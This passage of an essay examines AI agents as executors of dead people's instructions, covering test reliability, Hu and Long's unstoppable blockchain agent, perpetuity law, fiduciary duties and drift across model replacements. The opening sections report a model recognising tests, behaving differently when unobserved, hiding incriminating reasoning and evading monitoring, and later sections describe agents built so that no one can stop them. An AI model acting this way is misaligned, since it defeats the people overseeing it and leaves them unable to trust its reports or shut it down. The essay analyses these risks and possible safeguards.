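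An agent's ability to detect tests could greatly lower its measured failure rate. Suppose an agent skips one payment in ten when it sees no sign of a test, and none when it suspects one. Testers would measure a failure rate of 5.9 per cent if it suspected a test in 41 per cent of trials, but only 0.5 per cent if it suspected one in 95 per cent. In both cases, it would still skip one payment in ten when it saw no sign of a test.

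Astra may not be like this, since a model can recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow, so he reads the new models' similar scores on most alignment tests as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. The scores alone don't show whether he is right, but they are weaker evidence of good behaviour than the same scores would be from a model that could not recognise tests.

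Researchers can also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI reports that this reasoning has become less informative, because GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in it. Astra sometimes avoided detection in tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from cases where it had told the model to evade monitoring.

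For Ruth's payments, this loss may not matter much. A bank statement shows whether the money left her account, whatever reasoning the agent wrote down. The diaries are a harder case because an empty folder does not prove that the agent kept no copy.

### Thirty years of payments

If Ruth's payments continued for thirty years, the agent would have to make 360 of them. Testers can estimate how often it fails at a single payment, but to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, they would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble the real task so closely that the agent could not tell the difference.

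Even a reliable figure for single payments would be little help in predicting mistakes that persist. If the town's account details changed after three years and the agent kept using the old ones, the remaining 324 payments could all fail. In ordinary work, someone usually notices and complains after the first or second failure. A standing order has no score to maximise, so Ruth could reduce the risk for a fixed monthly sum by having the agent set one up at her bank during her lifetime. She would still depend on the agent for anything that needs judgement, such as finding out whether the charity has moved or closed.

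Test results also go out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and the newer model did worse at reporting obstacles in two tests, though its workplace conduct improved. At that pace, thirty years would bring nearly 150 new models. A company that tested Ruth's agent in the first year would have learned very little about the system making the payments thirty years later.

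A more direct test could borrow Højmark and colleagues' design. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents describing regular audits of dead people's estates, and another on documents in which nobody audits them. They could then give both copies instructions from a principal who has died, along with an easy way to skip the work. If the copies paid equally often, that would be better evidence for Ruth than any number of coding tests. The test would still cover only one model, over simulated months instead of real decades.

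## What changes when the executor is an AI agent

If Ruth's agent passed every such test and followed her instructions for as long as she had asked, the town would get its money. But the agent would also keep her house boarded up long after a human executor would have died, lost interest or decided that the idea was foolish. Some writers think this makes an AI executor different in kind from a human one, though that depends mostly on whether anybody can still stop it.

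### An executor nobody can dismiss

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* imagines an executor beyond anyone's control. Its designers, Botao Amber Hu and Iris Long, wrote it in the format of a technical standard for Ethereum, a public blockchain, and built a website where people can draft an agentic will. The site simulates what each agent would do, but nobody can activate one. If someone could, it would work like this:

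1. While she is alive, the principal tells an AI interviewer what the agent may say, spend and refuse, how long it should last and what may end it. She can revise her answers and watch a simulated agent deal with, say, a grieving relative or an impostor.
2. After her death, witnesses and records establish that she has died, and nobody can change her instructions any more.
3. Her money passes to the agent, which pays for its own computing and hires other agents for work it cannot do.
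4. The agent continues until someone ends it by a method she accepted in advance, such as a vote of her descendants or a court's decision.

The agent would run on sealed hardware that even the machine's owner could not alter. If the owner disappeared, anyone who held the agent's memories could restart it elsewhere and collect a reward. A court could therefore stop the agent only if Ruth had given courts that power, whereas it can remove a human executor regardless of the will's terms. Hu and Fangting describe a similar outcome in a fictional standard dated 2035, but there the principal's death cuts the agent off from human control by accident.

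This is a difference in kind, but it comes from the infrastructure, not the AI. If a company ran the same agent on its own servers, a judge could order the company to turn it off. Hu and Long also accept that a blockchain lasts only as long as people maintain it, although no particular person can shut it down.

An unstoppable agent would still have less control over houses than over digital money. Hull & Hull's *Robo-Executor* (2026) explains that an AI system cannot be an estate trustee in Ontario because it is not a legal person. Where similar rules apply, a court could give Ruth's house to her heirs regardless of what she had told the agent. The agent could keep offering builders money to board up the windows, but the new owners could send the builders away. The agent's payments to the town would be much harder to stop.

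### A fund that spends only what it earns

Hu and Long limit the agent's spending to what its fund earns, so it never uses up the capital. If its income falls, the agent cuts back first to memorial work, then to preserving an archive, and finally to dormancy. Anyone can revive it by adding money.

Suppose Ruth leaves the agent £200,000, which earns 4 per cent a year. The agent could spend £8,000 a year, but with inflation at 2.5 per cent, £8,000 in a hundred years would buy only what £677 buys now. To keep up with prices, it would have to save £5,000 of the first year's income and spend £3,000.

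Either way, the agent could not pay school fees of £15,000 a year, even with £200,000 in its account. The limit suits instructions that last forever, such as keeping the footpath open, but blocks one that would help a living child and then end. Critics of dead-hand control would want close to the opposite.

### What the first participants asked for

The website has produced four early observations, which Hu and Long describe as qualitative and preliminary:

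- One participant wanted the agent to maintain their social media photos for ever and retouch the bad ones, explaining, "I don't want to look worse dead than I did alive."
- Another, from a background of Chinese ancestor veneration, wanted it to bless the grandchildren every year at Qingming, a festival for honouring ancestors. The grandchildren could send it cryptocurrency as an offering, which it would spend on its own upkeep.
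- Some Buddhist wills told the agent to keep giving to charity through the author's future lives, although a machine that cannot stop fits poorly with a doctrine of letting go.
- Christian participants wanted an agent that would speak about them but never *as* them. One asked whether repaying people for past wrongs after death would "still count as me".

These are a few people's answers about an imaginary service, so we can't tell from them how common any such wish is. Most of the requests would place little burden on other people, and none is much like Ruth's order to keep a house empty. Several people asked for something permanent, but the website offers permanence, which may have prompted them. The people Sim and colleagues interviewed in Singapore were planning for lost capacity, and they wanted their agent to stop once it had conveyed their wishes. Many people may have no settled view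 about how long an agent should act for them, in which case the default a company chooses could matter a great deal.

### How an agent learns that someone has died

Because only other people can report a person's death, Hu and Long's design lets anyone claim that Ruth has died, provided they put down a deposit. Official records, witnesses she named and the length of her silence all count as evidence, and she decides beforehand how much weight each has. A period for objections follows, which is shorter when the evidence is stronger. For example, if a death certificate led to a wait of 30 days, evidence a tenth as strong might lead to one of 300. Any authenticated sign of life from Ruth, such as a single digital signature, defeats the claim, and the claimant loses the deposit.

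Someone who has lost her password may be alive and unable to prove it. Guardians can suspend the process for a person who has lost capacity, but Hu and Long concede that the design would eventually declare dead some missing people who are still alive. They also point out that money payable on death works like a bounty on someone's life.

Even a low error rate would affect many people if such agents became common. With one false declaration for every 10,000 users, a service with a million users would treat 100 living people as dead. Ruth could recover from a few mistaken payments, but she could not get her diaries back. The agent should therefore start with reversible tasks, and delete the diaries only after an official has registered her death and the executor has agreed.

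Existing chatbots are much less careful. In *Dead Men Tell No Tales*, van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou (2025) tested two of them with requests about dead users. ChatGPT indicated that anyone with access to the account could have the chat history deleted without any check that the user had died. Replika, a companion app, said it had no reliable way to verify a death. These tests were preliminary, and a chatbot may describe its own company's procedures wrongly.

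### Agents with an off switch

Morris and Brubaker (2024), in *Generative Ghosts*, discuss AI agents that represent a dead person and can act in the world. They expect many to begin as assistants that imitate a living user, for instance by answering unimportant emails, and to continue after the user dies. Such an agent might earn an income for the family, help settle a dispute about a will or, if the rules allowed, help manage a trust. It could stay as the person was at death or evolve as it received new information.

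A company would host most of these agents, so they could end if the company failed, the family stopped paying, or the software no longer ran on newer machines. Morris and Brubaker also suggest that a secure "kill switch" may be important in case someone hacks an agent, or its principal designed it to harass the living, such as an abusive spouse who leaves behind an agent that continues the abuse.

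That example is a strong objection to letting principals alone decide how their agents can be ended, because a man who builds an agent to torment his widow is very unlikely to give her the power to stop it.

### Catanzaro's new kind of perpetuity

In *Algorithmic Dead Hands* (2024), Catanzaro argues that AI would give testators unprecedented control over property and heirs. Language models could draw on the vast amounts of personal data that companies already collect and apply a dead person's intentions indefinitely. Catanzaro fears that the result would be a "techno-feudal Necrocracy", with property that nobody can sell and wealth in very few hands. Legislatures weakened the rule against perpetuities without anticipating software that could do this, so Catanzaro urges them to restore strict limits.

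AI makes perpetual trusts more tempting. Settlors who wanted flexibility used to have to leave decisions to later trustees, but an agent that could apply Ruth's attitudes to new situations might seem to give her both control and flexibility for centuries. Two McGuireWoods lawyers proposed an AI trustee trained by the settlor, with much the same aim.

But the old rule might do little to stop such an agent. Suppose Ruth gave money outright to a company that promised to have its agent follow her instructions. The company would own the money immediately, so there would be no uncertainty about ownership for the rule to limit, even if the agent obeyed her for a thousand years.

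Shepard's *Which the Deader Hand* replies to the American Law Institute's earlier case against perpetual trusts, which Waggoner reported. Shepard compares the rule against perpetuities to "a medieval barber's amputation saw" and wants a more precise tool. Shepard argues that the rule largely responded to problems that the law now handles in other ways, such as property that owners could not sell.

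Catanzaro could answer that AI would bring those problems back. That seems true only where the settlor has forbidden a sale, since an AI agent allowed to sell land could do so as easily as a human trustee. Catanzaro's concern is a good reason to limit how long an agent may act for the dead, but a weaker reason to bring back calculations about lives in being.

### What an AI executor might do better

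A fair comparison sets AI executors against self-interested human executors as well as conscientious ones. The trustee in *Keech v Sandford* took a child's lease for himself, and the hospitals Turgot described cut their beds while keeping their chaplains. An AI agent has no use for a lease and no relatives to employ, so it lacks these motives for disregarding a principal's wishes.

However, the company that runs an AI executor may have its own interests, and could program the agent to choose investments that pay the company a commission. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks proposes a duty of loyalty that would bar self-dealing and kickbacks. Without such a rule, an AI executor could treat all estates consistently while cheating every one of them.

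Low cost is a clearer advantage. A trustee who charges 1 per cent a year takes about 26 per cent of a fund over thirty years, so a cheaper agent would leave more for the niece. The agent could also carry out small wishes that no professional would bother with, such as playing Dusty Springfield's records to her cat every night.

But cheap agents could be a nuisance in large numbers. If 1,000 people died in a town every year and a tenth of them left a permanent agent, there would be 10,000 after a century. A single agent that pays to have a bench repainted green is harmless, but residents would have much less to decide if 10,000 agents had standing orders about benches, paths and shopfronts.

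An AI executor might also be good at applying an instruction to facts the principal never foresaw. If Ruth's niece trained as an electrician, the agent could search thirty years of messages, which a human executor might never do, and find that Ruth had once praised a cousin's apprenticeship.

Brown thinks that such judgement requires a human conscience. He gives the example of trustees, who must normally sell property for the best price but may reasonably refuse the highest bidder if, say, the bidder is in financial trouble. Li (2024), in *Artificial Fiduciaries*, offers a reply by citing the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who argued that society needs compassionate judgement rather than compassionate judges. On that approach, it matters whether the system achieves the results the law requires of a fiduciary, and an agent can consider a bidder's finances without having a conscience. Li accepts,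 though, that AI has difficulty with complex ethical dilemmas.

### How human failings have helped the living

Hu and Long call trust in human executors a "safety valve". Max Brod refused to burn Kafka's papers, and they observe that a faithful agent would have burned them. Other human executors die or tire of the job, which gives a successor the chance to reconsider.

Courts have also loosened old instructions. According to a review on Jotwell, American judges tend to find that donors had a general wish to help charity, even when this is improbable. The Uniform Trust Code makes the same assumption, which nobody can dispute after 21 years. The reviewer concludes that charitable trusts eventually preserve their founders' names but not their visions. An AI executor that obeyed court orders would be subject to the same rules, so much of this flexibility could remain without human trustees.

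Human weakness is an indiscriminate safeguard. A bored trustee may neglect the niece's fees as easily as the empty house, and a dishonest one will steal from either fund. Relying on such failings would be bad design, but they have one merit: a principal cannot opt out of them. Turgot's founders could write "for ever" in their documents, but their trustees would still die. If AI executors remove this check, the law needs to replace it with one that Ruth cannot waive.

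AI agents can also refuse instructions. For example, a developer may train its models not to harass a widow, whoever gives the order. But that refusal would follow a policy for millions of users, whereas Brod knew Kafka and had read the novels, so he could judge what burning them would destroy.

### What could replace those failings

Expiry dates work even when nobody is paying attention. If Ruth's instructions lapsed every 21 years unless a living person renewed them, her house would probably become a home again after 21 years at the latest. But some good instructions would also lapse through neglect. If the footpath had a 90 per cent chance of renewal each time, it would have only a 59 per cent chance of surviving five renewals. The agent could reduce that risk by reminding people of the deadline, as long as it did not spend Ruth's money campaigning for renewal.

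Giving courts the power to amend instructions would usually sacrifice less fidelity, because a judge normally starts from what the principal wanted. But judges can be wrong about that, as Foley perhaps was about Pulitzer, and somebody has to pay for the case. A court must also be able to control the agent, which probably means giving a living custodian the technical ability to stop it. A custodian who stood to inherit the fund would be tempted to use that power, so the law could let the custodian pause the agent but require a court's approval to shut it down permanently.

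People also need to know how to object. *Beloved Afterlives* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined the public documents of 93 services, most of them for memorials or AI representations of dead people and pets. For 82 services, the documents gave little or no information about how an affected person could object or seek redress. Few of these services resemble executors. Some may have private procedures, but these would be of little use to Ruth's niece if she couldn't find them.

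A human co-trustee could notice when an instruction had become harmful, but only with enough time to check the agent's work. Family Wealth Report warns that human review becomes a "legal fiction" when an AI system adjusts investments faster than anyone can follow. If an agent made 500 trades a day and each took two minutes to review, reviewing a day's trades would take the co-trustee almost 17 hours. Ruth's agent makes one payment a month to the town, so a person could easily check its work.

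The co-trustee also needs a reason to care. FFI Practitioner's *The Fiduciary Vacuum* describes a trust, already permitted in several jurisdictions, in which an outside director chooses the investments but owes no fiduciary duty, the trustee is not liable for following the director, and the beneficiaries learn nothing. If the director then leaves the choices to an AI system, it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a loss. A co-trustee who is liable for mistakes would be a better safeguard, but Ruth would again depend on someone who might be lazy or disagree with her.

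Spending caps affect expensive wishes most. If the law barred anyone from tying up more than, say, £50,000 of property for a purpose, the agent could look after the footpath but could not keep a house worth £400,000 empty. Nobody would have to decide whether Ruth's reasons were good. A cap would also block some expensive projects that deserve to last, although their founders could still set up a charity. The law would need to apply the cap to all of a person's agents together, or a rich principal could avoid it by creating twenty.

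### When a new model takes over

An AI executor that worked for thirty years could run on more than a hundred models in turn. Hu and Long separate the will, which stays fixed, from the agent's growing memory and from the model that interprets both. They write that the agent "may become more capable; it may not become someone else". They leave some problems open, including how to prevent a new model from drifting away from a will that nobody can amend.

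The new system needs to understand the instruction as its predecessor did, but it probably doesn't need to be the same agent. When a human trustee retires, a stranger can take over and the trust continues, because the duties belong to the office. A new model might read the same words differently, though. Ruth wanted her path open to "the public". The first model might think she meant walkers, its successor might include cyclists, and a later one might include delivery robots.

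Small differences between successive models could add up. Suppose each new model answers 0.5 per cent of such questions differently from the one before, and no later model reverses a change. After 150 replacements, the agent would give the original answer to only about 47 per cent of them.

Ruth could reduce this drift by answering a few hundred hypothetical questions while she is alive, perhaps during a rehearsal like the one Hu and Long's website offers. The company could then test every new model against her own answers instead of its predecessor's, which would stop errors from building up on those questions. A model could pass this test and still go wrong on a question she had never considered.

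Keeping the original model would avoid drift. But it might have security flaws that nobody repairs, and Morris and Brubaker note that old software may not run on future infrastructure. While the original model still works, the company could use it as a second opinion and ask a human trustee to decide when it and its replacement give different answers.

Some disagreements would be improvements. If the first model decided that "school fees" excluded an apprenticeship and a better one included it, the agent might come closer to what Ruth meant, but she would no longer be there to confirm it. Shi and DiFranzo argue that permission to represent someone can become incomplete as models and controllers change. The same seems true of permission to act. Ruth's approval of the model she used is only weak evidence that she would have trusted one released decades after her death.

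This problem largely doesn't affect the diaries, because whichever model is running when Ruth dies can delete them once her executor agrees. For the footpath, a living person should review how each new model interprets her instruction before that model takes over.
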